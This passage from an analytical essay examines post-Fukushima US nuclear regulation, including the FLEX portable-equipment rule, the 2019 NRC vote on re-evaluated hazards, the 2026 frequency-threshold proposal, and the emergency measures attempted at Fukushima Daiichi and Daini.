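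FLEX might have struggled to pass a cost-benefit test. The American industry estimates that it spent more than $4 billion on post-Fukushima improvements, or about $40 million for each of roughly 100 reactors. That includes the vents, the pool gauges and new studies of earthquakes and floods, but is near the bottom of the European Commission's range for EU plants. Under the assumptions above, and without discounting, $40 million pays off only if it cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion accident by at least 1 in 100,000. Risk studies often put an American reactor's total chance of core damage at a few in 100,000 per year, and not all core damage leads to a large release, so FLEX would have to remove a good share of the remaining risk.

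FLEX looks like better value if the accident rate is estimated from operating history. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents with very large releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, FLEX would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident in ten. The rate is probably too high for American plants, since neither accident happened at one, and FLEX could not have prevented Chernobyl. Whether FLEX was worth the money depends on the true rate, which may lie between this estimate and the earlier one.

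The Commission did apply the cost test when it turned the orders into a permanent regulation. NRC (2015) proposed a rule covering the FLEX strategies, pool gauges, drills and training. The staff had also wanted to require severe accident management guidelines, which tell operators what to do once the core is damaged. The calculated reduction in risk was small, so the staff justified the guidelines mainly as a layer of defence in depth. Chairman Stephen Burns approved the proposal only with that requirement removed (*Chairman Burns Comments on SECY-15-0065*). The Commission took it out, and the guidelines remained a voluntary industry commitment.

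### Filtered vents

The second order of March 2012 applied to 31 American boiling water reactors with small containments, including 23 of the same general type as Fukushima's units 1 to 5. When the core overheats, steam and hydrogen can quickly raise the pressure in a small containment. A vent lets gas out before the containment fails, but some radioactive material escapes with it. A filter can trap most of that material by passing the gas through water, sand or metal fibres. Sweden, France and several other European countries had fitted filters long before Fukushima.

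In November 2012 the NRC's staff recommended requiring filtered vents. The staff estimated the cost at around $15 million per reactor, against about $2 million for a vent that could work during a severe accident but had no filter. They conceded that the benefits they could put in dollars did not exceed the cost of either option. They argued that filters were justified anyway, because the containment is the last barrier to a radioactive release and the containments at the affected reactors were weak.

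In March 2013 the Commission chose the cheaper option, ordering vents that would work during a severe accident and telling the staff to study filtering as a possible regulation. The industry proposed pumping water into the damaged reactor or its containment, which would cool the debris and trap much of the radioactive material at a much lower cost than filters. In 2015 the staff's more detailed study found that the risk of fatal cancer to people living near these plants would be far below the agency's safety goal even without filters. The Commission ended the work that August.

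The decision is defensible because water does much of what a filter does and also helps to protect the containment floor. But the water strategy needs a pump, a path for the water into the reactor and a crew who can reach both, whereas some filters need almost no attention once the vent is open. The calculation included little of the benefit of a filter that still works when everything else has gone wrong in a way the analysts had not modelled. The staff tried to count that benefit by appealing to defence in depth, but the backfit rule gives the Commission no clear way to weigh it.

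### The British test

The American regulator has to show that a backfit is worth its cost, but British law puts the burden of proof on the operator. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already defined that phrase in 1949, in a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed. An employer must take a precaution unless it can prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk the precaution would remove.

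"Grossly" has no official numerical definition. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s, British safety officials suggested that a cost might have to be about twice the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate where the risk to the public was low, and about ten times the benefit where it was high. In the example above, a measure with a benefit of $40 million would remain compulsory until its cost reached between $80 million and $400 million, depending on the risk.

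Sizewell B in Suffolk is a practical example. It is a pressurised water reactor based on an American design and closely related to Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas. After Fukushima its operator, EDF Energy, installed passive recombiners, which use a catalyst to turn hydrogen back into water without any power. The NRC also reviewed hydrogen control after Fukushima, but in 2016 it closed the review without new requirements for reactors of this type, because their large containments can tolerate a good deal of burning hydrogen. The legal duty may not fully explain the difference, since passive recombiners had already become common in Europe. Still, the two tests lead to different decisions on measures like this one, which are cheap and have a small benefit.

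The British test also depends on the estimate of risk, because ten times a tiny number can still be tiny. A disproportion factor of ten covers a tenfold underestimate, but it doesn't help if the operator has left the accident out altogether.

American policy is moving further from this approach. The NRC has long required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which resembles the British duty. On 1 July 2026 it proposed removing that standard and relying on explicit dose limits, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Officials said the standard had led to excessive conservatism and open-ended expectations at very low doses.

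### The 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. His executive order required the agency to adopt thresholds, based on data where feasible, to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". It also called for stricter limits on the design changes that the NRC may demand once construction has begun. The NRC responded with a package of 17 measures on licensing, siting, emergency planning and other matters, which it estimates would save the industry and the agency $1.86 billion, or $802 million after discounting at 7%.

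One of the measures would define design basis events and beyond-design-basis events by the frequency of the initiating event. The draft guide DG-1454 lists the frequencies, and applicants could propose others if they justified them.

| Frequency of the initiating event, per reactor-year | Category | What the applicant has to analyse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Design basis event | Traditional conservative analysis, showing that safety-related equipment can cope |
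| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Beyond-design-basis event | Realistic analysis that can count any equipment the event has not disabled, with a check for cliff-edge effects |
| Less than 1 in a million | Not credible | Nothing, unless another regulation requires it |

The guide cautiously uses the upper 95% confidence bound on an event's frequency. If the best estimate is 1 in 30,000 but the data can't rule out 1 in 8,000, the event counts as a design basis event.

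The NRC staff chose the frequency of the initiating event, rather than that of the whole accident that might follow, because applicants can find data on it more easily and don't need a full risk study. They explained this on 8 July 2026 to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews the agency's work (*737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

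Any single operator action or control-system failure that could put the plant in an undesirable state would remain a design basis event, regardless of its frequency. The standard calculation that assumes a large release of radioactive material into the containment would also remain part of the design basis, however unlikely the accident that would cause the release.

Kevin Coyne of the NRC staff told the committee that the thresholds would leave most events where they are on the traditional list for existing plants. He said the ejection of a control rod, which causes a sudden surge in the chain reaction, would probably move down a category. But the loss of one of the main electrical boards that feed safety equipment, which happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years, would probably be added to the list, and Coyne thought that would be difficult for an operating plant to deal with.

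The best evidence for the method is that it would add a fairly common electrical fault that the old list had missed. Fukushima showed how much a plant depends on its electrical boards. An existing plant could adopt the new definitions voluntarily, but the staff intend to require it to adopt all of them, so it could not drop the rare events without adding the common ones. The definitions would be mandatory for new applications submitted at least 180 days after the rule takes effect.

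### What would happen to FLEX and the aircraft rule

The NRC's summary of the package lists no change to section 50.155, the FLEX rule. The new definitions also wouldn't change how events specifically addressed by other regulations are treated, and the agency gives station blackout and failed shutdowns as examples. FLEX should be protected in the same way, because its rule assumes a loss of power and cooling regardless of how often that happens.

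The package would still let a company propose its own alternative to acceptance criteria anywhere in the main licensing regulations without applying for an exemption. The company would have to show that its alternative provides the same level of safety, which is a stricter test than the one for exemptions. A designer whose reactor can cool itself for weeks without power might reasonably ask to keep a smaller stock of portable equipment.

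The NRC has also proposed to let section 50.150 expire, its 2009 rule on aircraft impacts for new reactor designs. Designers have to show that if a large airliner hit the plant, the core would stay cooled or the containment would stay intact, with little action by the operators. They must show something similar for the spent fuel. A frequency threshold can't settle whether the rule is worth keeping, because a deliberate attack has no stable frequency. FLEX would not replace the rule, because NEI leaves attacks out of FLEX. The requirement for explosions and large fires would not replace it either, because that requirement does not make new buildings stronger.

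### The committee's comments and the critics

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package at a high level and called the thresholds "viable" in its letter to the NRC's chairman of 24 July 2026, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It also warned that the speed and breadth of the changes could cause contradictions, and that removing detailed requirements could create new vulnerabilities.

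The committee had four comments on the thresholds. It suggested adding limits on the consequences of events in each category, because frequency is only one part of risk. It noted that another licensing method, which many designers of advanced reactors use, defines the same terms differently and applies different cut-offs. It questioned a statement in the guide about defence in depth. It also asked the staff to explain why the guide restricts when an applicant may add an independent equipment failure to an initiating event. In its draft letter, the committee had been blunter on this last point, saying that assuming extra failures is generally conservative and that a regulator's reason for restricting it was unclear.

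One member, Robert Martin, worried that applicants would use risk calculations to treat the rules on failed shutdowns as a formality. The staff replied that the proposal would not remove those requirements, though a calculation might support a request for an exemption. Another member, Thomas Roberts, noted that the rule on failed shutdowns is based on a frequency of 1 in 100,000, while the new guide would count events as credible down to 1 in a million. Coyne replied that applicants commonly use the 1 in 100,000 figure in requests for exemptions from that rule, and that the staff would consider each case on its merits.

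At the meeting, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected to the direction of the whole package. He said public confidence depends on uniform standards that don't rely heavily on staff judgement, and that the NRC was pushing risk calculations beyond what the techniques could support. Jon Facemire of NEI thought the thresholds were reasonable and in line with precedent. He asked whether companies using the other licensing method, which considers events down to 1 in 2 million, could switch to the easier limit of 1 in a million.

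Lyman's worry about discretion is partly justified here, because the numbers are in guidance and applicants can propose their own. However, the traditional list of design basis events also depended on judgement, and a published number is easier to dispute than an inherited list.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the comment period closed on 31 August. In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had earlier said the Commission might not review it until early 2027.

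### What 20,000 reactor-years can show

Data can support these thresholds for faults that happen fairly often. For rarer events, operating experience soon runs out.

Suppose an event has never happened in N reactor-years. If its true frequency is λ per reactor-year and occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the value of λ at which that chance falls to 5%:

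e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N

With 20,000 reactor-years of world experience, the bound is 3/20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is above the guide's threshold for a design basis event. If regulators relied on operating experience alone, they would have to assign the top category to every event that anyone can describe but nobody has seen.

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 reactor-years without an occurrence. With about 440 reactors running, the world should reach that total in the late 2040s. A bound of 1 in a million would take 3 million reactor-years, or nearly 7,000 years at the present rate.

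Even this bound is generous, because it treats all reactors as alike. Thousands of uneventful years at plants on inland rivers are no evidence about tsunamis off Fukushima. American experience makes up roughly a quarter of the world's, and by itself gives a weaker bound of about 6 in 10,000. A new type of reactor has no operating record, so 3/N gives no bound.

The threshold also applies to each event or group of similar events, not to their total. If an applicant leaves out a hundred unrelated events, each with a frequency just under 1 in a million, their combined frequency is almost 1 in 10,000. Most of them would probably not damage the core, but nobody would have to check. The combined frequency an applicant can leave out depends a good deal on how strictly the staff apply the part of the guide on grouping events.

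All of this applies only to events that someone has described. An unidentified hazard has no estimated frequency and falls into none of the categories. In practice it gets the same treatment as an event rarer than 1 in a million, although nobody has shown that it is rare.

### Models, margins and defence in depth

Defenders of the thresholds can reply that engineers use models to estimate the frequency of rare events, rather than just waiting for them to happen. Inspectors find cracks and small leaks in pipes far more often than pipes break, and engineers can use the physics of crack growth to estimate how often breaks will follow. Geologists can trace floods and earthquakes back thousands of years. The NRC's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* also gives applicants guidance on finding initiating events and tracing the sequences that could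 follow them.

Models can produce very small probabilities from modest amounts of data. If an accident needs two independent failures, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the combined chance is 1 in a million, and a few thousand reactor-years provide enough data to support each estimate. But this calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of Fukushima Daiichi's 13 diesel generators had a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 of them together would be less than 1 in a billion trillion. In fact, a single flood disabled 12 of them. Risk analysts allow for such common causes, but they estimate the allowance largely from causes that have already occurred.

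The confidence bound doesn't solve this problem because it covers only uncertainty about the numbers in a model, not mechanisms that the model leaves out. However careful the statistics, TEPCO's 6.1 m calculation would not have given 14 m, because the method left out the trench off the plant.

The better reply is that plants have protections besides the frequency thresholds. Conservative analysis leaves margins that help in accidents nobody analysed. The assumed release into the containment and the rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns apply whatever the frequency. Applicants also have to show that defence in depth is adequate for the middle category of events. On this view, the thresholds determine only which events get detailed analysis, and the other protections deal with mistakes in the list.

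This is a good argument when applied to today's large water-cooled reactors. It also means the thresholds are safe only if the rules that ignore frequency, of which FLEX is the clearest example, stay in place.

The argument is weaker for new designs. The draft guide states that a reactor meeting the NRC's main licensing regulations automatically has adequate defence in depth. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed for large water-cooled reactors, for which the agency wrote those regulations. It did not think this was evident for advanced reactors with unfamiliar coolants and passive safety systems, because the rules on blackouts and failed shutdowns came from experience with water-cooled plants. The committee suggested that the staff spell out when compliance is enough and add guidance for designs that need a separate assessment.

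## Does FLEX really do without a list of hazards?

The case for the NRC's frequency thresholds depends on rules like FLEX to handle events missing from the list of hazards. FLEX can only do that if its pumps, generators and connection points survive whatever blacked out the plant. A crew can connect a generator without knowing why the power is off, but whoever chose its storage shed had to decide which hazards the shed should withstand.

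Several commenters on the permanent FLEX rule wanted it to name particular hazards, such as solar storms, cyberattacks on the grid and explosions in nearby gas pipelines. The NRC refused in the notice that added the rule to the Code of Federal Regulations, because the range of events outside the design basis has no limit. It told operators instead to assume a severe loss of function and then consider how the initiating event might affect their equipment and plans, a step that requires a list of hazards.

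### How hazards come back in

NEI 12-06, the industry's guide to FLEX, lists five classes of hazard: earthquakes, floods, high winds, extreme cold with snow and ice, and extreme heat. Each operator works out which ones apply to its site, though every site has to consider earthquakes and heat. Whether wind and cold apply depends on the region, so the operator of Palo Verde, in the Arizona desert, lists neither.

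An operator can leave out flooding if the plant stands above its design basis flood, which NEI calls a "dry" site. A site that relies on a seawall, a levee or temporary barriers doesn't count as dry, because barriers can fail.

The operator must then give the equipment "reasonable protection" from the hazards that apply. Under a later edition of the guide, this means that no single outside event should destroy so much equipment that the site can't serve all its reactors. The standard is looser than the one for safety-related equipment. Storage buildings can be designed to the ordinary American code for structural loads instead of the plant's own design earthquake or tornado, and they may buckle as long as the crew can still get the equipment out.

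For floods, the operator has three options:

- keep the equipment above the flood level in the most recent analysis of the site
- keep it in a building designed to protect it from the flood
- keep it below the flood level, if the crew would have enough warning to move it and the procedures tell them to.

Operators can also protect different sets of equipment against different hazards. A site might keep one set in a strong building on low ground, in case of tornadoes, and another in a light shed on a hill, in case of floods. This is cheaper than building one store that can survive everything, but it works only if the hazards come separately. NEI does not ask operators to plan for two unrelated extreme events at once, which is reasonable because the chance is tiny. But a single earthquake could wreck the shed and also break a dam upstream, flooding the strong building.

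The equipment also has to reach the connection point before the plant's installed systems stop working, so the operator needs a vehicle and a usable route as well as a good storage building.

### Fukushima Daiichi under the American guide

If TEPCO had bought FLEX equipment in 2010 and followed NEI's guide, it could have ignored flooding. Its accepted tsunami height was 6.1 m, and the ground at units 1 to 4 was about 10 m above the sea, so the site would have counted as dry.

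TEPCO would have built its sheds to withstand earthquakes and probably wind and snow. The most convenient place for them would have been close to the reactors, where the crew could connect the pumps quickly. The 14 m wave would have put sheds there under about 4 m of water. A spare set stored at the same level would not have helped.

If TEPCO had used the tsunami height of about 15 m from its trial calculation, the site would still have flooded. But TEPCO could have kept the pumps and generators on the high ground behind the reactors, about 35 m above the sea, which would have cost little more than a shed at the bottom of the hill. Waiting until after the earthquake to move them would have been a poor plan, because the large wave arrived only about 50 minutes later. With the equipment already on high ground, the crew would still have had to wait for the water to drain and clear a path through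 the debris, but they would have had pumps and generators to connect.

The pumps, hoses and procedures would have been much the same in both cases. The hazard estimate would mainly have affected where TEPCO kept the equipment, which would probably have determined whether it survived.

The crews at units 1 and 2 would also have started without batteries, which FLEX normally assumes are working. Some commenters wanted the rule to assume the loss of battery power too, and two members of the NRC's staff formally objected to the draft because it did not. The NRC still assumes working batteries when calculating how much time the crew has for each job, but it requires plans to include a fallback in which operators go to the steam-driven pump, run it by hand, and read instruments with portable meters. The NRC admits that these meters can read some temperature sensors but that many other sensors need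 more specialised equipment. Fukushima's crews would have been better off with this fallback than with TEPCO's procedures, but their situation would still have been far from the one FLEX was mainly designed for.

### What the 2012 re-evaluations found

On 12 March 2012, the day it issued the FLEX order, the NRC also sent operators a formal request for information under section 50.54(f) of its regulations. The NRC uses such requests to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Operators had to inspect their existing protection against earthquakes and floods, and recalculate both hazards using current data and the methods the agency applies to new plants. The NRC would then decide whether each plant needed changes. The results came too late for the FLEX order to take account of them.

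Operators of roughly two-thirds of American plants found flood hazards beyond the plants' original design, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019). That would be around 40 of the roughly 60 sites with working reactors. The higher flood levels came from extreme rain, upstream dam failures and storm surges. The Union is a critic of the NRC, but Stephen Burns, then an NRC commissioner, also wrote that some plants' design bases clearly did not cover floods their operators had calculated.

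The count doesn't show how dangerous the floods are, because it includes a plant whether the new level is a few centimetres higher or several metres. The group's most striking example is Palisades in Michigan, where the new level for intense local rain was more than 25 feet (7.6 m) above the level in the original design. Rain is very unlikely to collect that deep on open ground beside Lake Michigan, so the figure probably compares water levels on higher and lower parts of a sloping site. If so, it is a poor guide to how deep the water would be at the doors.

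The Union of Concerned Scientists gave no count for earthquakes, but said many of the seismic evaluations had raised similar concerns. Again, a higher hazard estimate does not always mean much more danger. In the central and eastern United States, much of the increase was in rapid vibration, which does less harm to large structures than slow shaking but can disturb electrical relays.

Operators then checked whether their FLEX plans would work under the new conditions, and NEI added methods for doing this to its guide. Plants with the largest increases in hazard had to do further studies. By early 2019 much of the work was complete. The remaining dispute was whether the law should require operators to protect FLEX equipment against the new hazard levels.

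### The staff's draft rule

In November 2014 the NRC's staff asked the Commission to confirm that FLEX plans must be able to cope with the re-evaluated floods. The Commission replied in March 2015, but its members later disagreed about what the reply meant. That November, after a unanimous vote, it published a proposed rule that would require operators to protect FLEX equipment against the new flood and earthquake levels.

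The staff revised this after public comment and sent the Commission a final draft on 15 December 2016. Operators would still have to address the new hazards but would have more freedom in how they did so. McCree (2016), the head of the staff, explained in *Draft Final Rule* that an operator could write a plan for one particular event. If the re-evaluated flood would not cut off the power or the heat sink, the plan would not have to assume that it did, and the crew could use all the equipment that survived.

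This would have added ordinary hazard planning to FLEX. The usual FLEX method starts from the lost functions, whereas a plan for a particular flood would start from the water level and work out what it damages. At a river site with several days' warning, the crew might shut the reactor down early, fill the tanks and put up barriers. That can be better than waiting for a blackout, but how well it works depends on how accurate the flood estimate is.

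The draft also set requirements for staffing, communications, training and drills, and for linking all the emergency plans. The staff estimated that the whole rule would cost $1.7 million per site. They argued that the part about new hazards was not a backfit, because it only carried out the 2012 order, which the NRC had already justified as necessary for adequate protection.

### The vote of January 2019

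The Commission took two years to decide, and Annie Caputo and David Wright joined it in the meantime. On 24 January 2019 Caputo, Wright and the chairman, Kristine Svinicki, all Republicans, voted to remove the requirement on new hazards. The two Democrats, Burns and Jeff Baran, voted against, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

The final rule requires reasonable protection only against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's design basis. The majority also left staffing, communications and drills to the guidance, under which operators practise at least once every eight years. The estimated cost of the rule fell to $110,000 per site.

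According to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the Commission's majority thought the 2012 orders already ensured adequate protection. The backfit rule requires a substantial increase in safety, and they saw no evidence that turning the guidance on drills, staffing and similar matters into law would provide one. They also thought the staff could deal with the new hazards through the review of individual plants already under way, and could still recommend changing or revoking a licence.

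The fullest version of the argument is in the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), which the majority rewrote before the rule came out. Under existing law, a plant's design basis must reflect the most severe natural events on record in its area, with a margin for the shortness of the record. Engineers had traditionally provided that margin through conservative calculations. In 2015 the Commission had told the staff to make the new flood assessments more realistic. The majority thought that adequate protection did not require old plants to meet hazard levels calculated with methods for new ones, and that generally requiring them to do so would not make the public substantially safer. The NRC could still order more protection for a particular plant that needed it.

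*Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the industry law firm Morgan Lewis, described the vote as one of several recent actions to make the agency apply the backfit rule more rigorously. It also called the result somewhat surprising.

### The dissents

Burns thought the majority had abandoned the main lesson of Fukushima, where TEPCO and its regulator had failed to act on new knowledge about natural hazards. The majority treated the 2012 orders as a complete answer, although the NRC had written them only a year after the accident, when it still had large gaps in its knowledge. He also argued that it would now be harder for the NRC to take account of FLEX equipment in other safety decisions about the plants, as operators wanted, because they did not have to show that the equipment could survive a flood based on up-to-date estimates.

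Baran called the rule a "hollow shell" that added nothing to the 2012 order. It let operators prepare for hazard levels that engineers had typically calculated decades earlier. In a letter to senators that the NRC (2019) released, he added that changes at individual plants were never meant to replace the general rule. He also argued that climate change would make the old estimates even less reliable by altering the frequency and intensity of floods, hurricanes and droughts.

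Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists made a similar criticism. In 2011 the NRC's task force had recommended that operators re-evaluate their hazards and, if necessary, update the design basis and strengthen their plants. The agency had required operators to do the calculations, but had no general requirement that they act on the results.

Two Democratic senators, Thomas Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse, asked where the change had come from. In a letter from the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (2019), they wrote that the NRC had told their staff that no public comment had asked for it. The industry had asked for more flexibility in handling the new hazards, and NEI's correspondence appeared to accept the requirement itself. NEI nevertheless welcomed the final rule.

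### Was the majority right?

The dispute is partly about what the Commission decided in 2015. The majority argued that the Commission had never declared that adequate protection required guarding against the new floods. If it had, they said, it would have had to consider whether the plants posed an imminent threat, and it had not done so.

This is weak evidence. In 2012 the NRC required FLEX as necessary for adequate protection even though its task force had found no imminent risk, so a measure can be necessary for adequate protection without an imminent risk. The proposed rule, which the Commission approved unanimously, also said explicitly that operators needed to meet its requirements to continue to show adequate protection in light of the new hazards. Burns and Baran seem to have been right about the history. A new majority is entitled to change its mind, but it should have said it was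 doing so.

The majority's better argument is that sites differ. A flood estimate 10 cm above the old level may need no response, whereas a much higher one may need a new wall, and a general rule does not distinguish such cases well. This is a strong reason not to make every plant rebuild its flood defences, but a much weaker reason not to make plants protect their portable equipment, which an operator can often do by putting it on higher ground. The staff's revised draft also let each operator choose its own method.

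The draft would have cost about $1.6 million more per site than the final rule. Under the same assumptions as for FLEX as a whole (a $200 billion accident, twenty years and no discounting), it would have been worth the money if it cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 2.5 million. But the backfit rule also requires a substantial increase in safety, and a gain that small is far below the cut-off NRC staff usually apply. So a cheap measure can be well worth its cost and still fail the test. If the majority was right that the backfit rule applied, the result is more a fault of the rule than of their reasoning.

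The majority could also point out that operators had already done most of the work, as Burns himself acknowledged, so a legal requirement would have changed little at first. But operators can later change their FLEX arrangements without asking the NRC as long as they still meet the rule, which now refers to the old hazard levels. The guide tells operators to use the most recent flood analysis, but it is not law, so an operator that moved its generators uphill in 2016 could make a case for moving them back down.

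### Which unlisted hazards does FLEX cover?

FLEX works best against combinations of known hazards that designers had considered only one at a time, which was the gap in TEPCO's planning. Nobody has to predict which combination will cut off power and cooling. A single event, such as an earthquake that also causes a flood, could still damage equipment in several places.

FLEX only partly covers known hazards that exceed a plant's design. It prepares the crew for the blackout that a large flood would cause, but the law doesn't require the equipment to survive that flood. In practice, many operators do more than the law requires by keeping several sets of equipment and considering newer hazard estimates when they store it. Fukushima's main failure involved a hazard of this kind, so the 2019 decision weakened FLEX against the type of hazard that the accident had most clearly warned about.

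FLEX should work as well against an unidentified hazard as against a storm if the hazard cuts off power and cooling but leaves the portable equipment usable. It may be of little use against hazards with other effects. The NRC says that the rule cannot deal with every conceivable event, and gives a meteorite strike as an example.

The same two questions apply to any hazard, whether or not anyone has described it.

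| Event | Does it cause the losses FLEX assumes? | Is the portable equipment likely to survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar storm that disables the grid for months | Only if the plant's own generators also fail or run out of fuel | Yes |
| Flood above the design level | Often | Depends on where it is stored |
| Earthquake stronger than the design level | Often | Probably some of it |
| Fire in the plant's control cables | Not necessarily | Yes |
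| Hidden corrosion in the reactor vessel | No | Yes, but it may not help |

Plants don't need a separate plan for a solar storm, because the pumps work the same way whatever the reason the grid is down. However, a severe storm could affect dozens of plants at once, and the two national response centres have only a few sets of equipment each.

A fire can disable a plant's cooling systems without causing a blackout. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled unit 1's emergency cooling systems while the site still had grid power. FLEX might help in such a case, because the ordinary emergency procedures can direct the crew to its portable pumps if a step to restore cooling fails. But the crew would also have to deal with the fire, which the FLEX plan doesn't assume and which might keep them out of some rooms.

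The clearest gap in FLEX is slow, hidden faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than 1 cm thick. The corrosion had gone on for years while power and cooling worked normally. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost water through the hole, and the crew would have needed the installed emergency pumps within minutes. FLEX starts when a safety function fails, so inspectors have to find faults like this before then.

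## Do portable and improvised measures work in practice?

FLEX also depends on people getting the equipment running before the installed systems fail. The evidence that they can comes from a few emergencies and a lot of modelling. A planned measure uses equipment that the operator has bought for the job and tested, with a connection point already fitted and a crew trained to use it, while an improvised measure uses whatever is at hand. Nearly everything TEPCO's staff tried at Fukushima Daiichi was improvised, so their failures are weak evidence against FLEX, which relies on planned measures, but they show in detail the problems a plan has to deal with.

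### Fire engines at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO kept three fire engines at the plant. It had improved its firefighting after an earthquake in 2007 started a fire at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another of its plants. On 11 March the tsunami wrecked one engine, and damaged roads trapped another near units 5 and 6. That left one engine for units 1 to 4.

At 17:12, about an hour and a half after the tsunami, the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, told his staff to consider pumping water into the reactors with fire engines. TEPCO's accident procedures did not cover this, so no team was responsible for it. The people who knew how to run the engines worked for a contractor. Staff also had to find the right inlet among the debris outside the turbine building. The first water went into unit 1 at about 04:00 the next morning.

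The table compares how long the fuel lasted after each reactor lost its cooling with how long it took to start pumping. The first two columns use the IAEA's estimates.

| Unit | Core damage began | Fire engine started pumping | Main causes of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4–5 hours after losing cooling | 12 hours after | No procedure, no trained team, an inlet hidden by debris |
| 3 | About 8 hours after | About 7 hours after | High pressure in the reactor |
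| 2 | About 8 hours after | About 8 hours after | Hoses wrecked by an explosion, high pressure, an engine out of fuel |

The water reached unit 1 far too late. It reached units 2 and 3 at about the time the fuel began to fail, so a crew with a rehearsed plan might have delivered it before then.

Starting the pump was not enough, however. TEPCO reported pumping 80 tonnes of water into unit 1 by 14:53 on 12 March, but by the Way–Wigner formula, a reactor of that size (1,380 MW of heat) would have boiled away about 115 tonnes over the same eleven hours. TEPCO concluded in 2013 that some of the water had not reached the reactors because it had escaped along branching pipes to other parts of the plant. A fire engine could easily have supplied 115 tonnes, so the problem was the route. Engineers can find such branches beforehand by tracing the pipes and testing the connection, but TEPCO had no reason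 to do this for a method it had not planned to use.

Ordinary problems also caused delays. Unit 3's supply of fresh water ran out after about three hours, and the crew took almost an hour to switch to seawater. At unit 2 the pressure finally fell at about 18:00 on 14 March, but at 19:20 staff found that the fire engine had run out of fuel. Radiation had prevented them from staying beside it. Water started flowing shortly before 20:00.

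### Batteries, cables and compressed air

Workers used batteries from buses and cars to restore power to gauges and valves. At 21:19 on 11 March, the water gauge in unit 1 showed a level 20 cm above the top of the fuel, but the IAEA estimates that the core was already damaged by then. The gauge compares the reactor's water with a reference column of water in a pipe. Some of that column had probably boiled away, so the gauge read too high even with its power restored.

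At unit 3, the crew needed about 120 volts to open the relief valves that would lower the reactor's pressure. They gathered ten 12-volt car batteries and wired them in series. The pressure fell at about 09:00 on 13 March, but TEPCO later concluded that an automatic system had probably opened the valves while the crew was still working on the wiring.

The effort to restore AC power came closest to changing the outcome. TEPCO ordered in power trucks, and the first ones arrived late on 11 March after travelling over broken roads and through traffic. Nearly all the switchboards had flooded, but staff found a usable one at unit 2. About 40 people then dragged a 200 m cable into place by hand, though it was about 10 cm thick and weighed more than a tonne. They planned to run small pumps that could inject water against the reactor's full pressure, without the need to open any relief valves. They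 finished connecting the cable at about 15:30 on 12 March. Unit 1's building exploded at 15:36, and the debris cut the cable.

Staff also had to vent unit 1's containment, whose pressure was well above its design limit. Yoshida ordered preparations just after midnight on 12 March. One team partly opened a valve by hand, but another turned back because of the radiation. Staff eventually found a portable compressor at a contractor's office and used it to open an air-driven valve. The pressure began to fall at about 14:30.

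Most of these measures did what the staff intended, but too late to save the core. Delay also made the remaining work harder, because once the fuel was damaged, radiation kept people away from the valves, and the explosions wrecked hoses, cables and fire engines that crews had set up for the neighbouring reactors. A plan for portable equipment therefore has to work before the fuel fails and at every reactor on the site.

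### Why Fukushima Daini recovered

TEPCO's other plant on that coast, Fukushima Daini, is about 12 km to the south. All four of its reactors were running when the earthquake struck. The tsunami was lower there, at about 9 m, and the main buildings stood 12 m above the sea. Water still reached some of those buildings and ruined most of the motors and switchboards for the seawater pumps on the shore. Units 1, 2 and 4 lost their ultimate heat sink.

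One line from the grid survived, so the control rooms kept their lights and gauges. Operators cooled the reactors with steam-driven pumps, lowered the pressure gradually, and then switched to ordinary electric pumps that work at low pressure. This kept the fuel covered, but heat built up in the containments, and by the early morning of 12 March the pools of water that absorb steam there had passed 100 °C at all three units.

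TEPCO had to restart the seawater pumps before the containments reached their pressure limit. About 200 people laid some 9 km of heavy cable by hand in little more than a day, and replacement motors arrived by air and road. The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, first gave priority to unit 2 but switched to unit 1 when it began to heat up faster. TEPCO restored the heat sink for unit 1 at 01:24 on 14 March, for unit 2 about six hours later and for unit 4 that afternoon, 58 to 72 hours after the tsunami. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by the next morning, and TEPCO never had to vent them.

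The improvisation at Daini, which commentators often present as a triumph, was remarkable, but the operators had to restore only one function, with the lights on, while installed pumps gave them more than two days. Masuda could redirect the work only because he had gauges showing which reactor was in most danger. If the last grid line had failed too, the operators would have been much closer to the position of the crews at Daiichi.

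Both plants were also lucky that the earthquake struck on a Friday afternoon, when the day staff and contractors were at work. NEI's guide to FLEX assumes that only the minimum shift is on site. At Daini, a night shift could not have laid 9 km of cable by hand without many more people, who would have had to travel on poor roads.

### The windstorm at Duane Arnold

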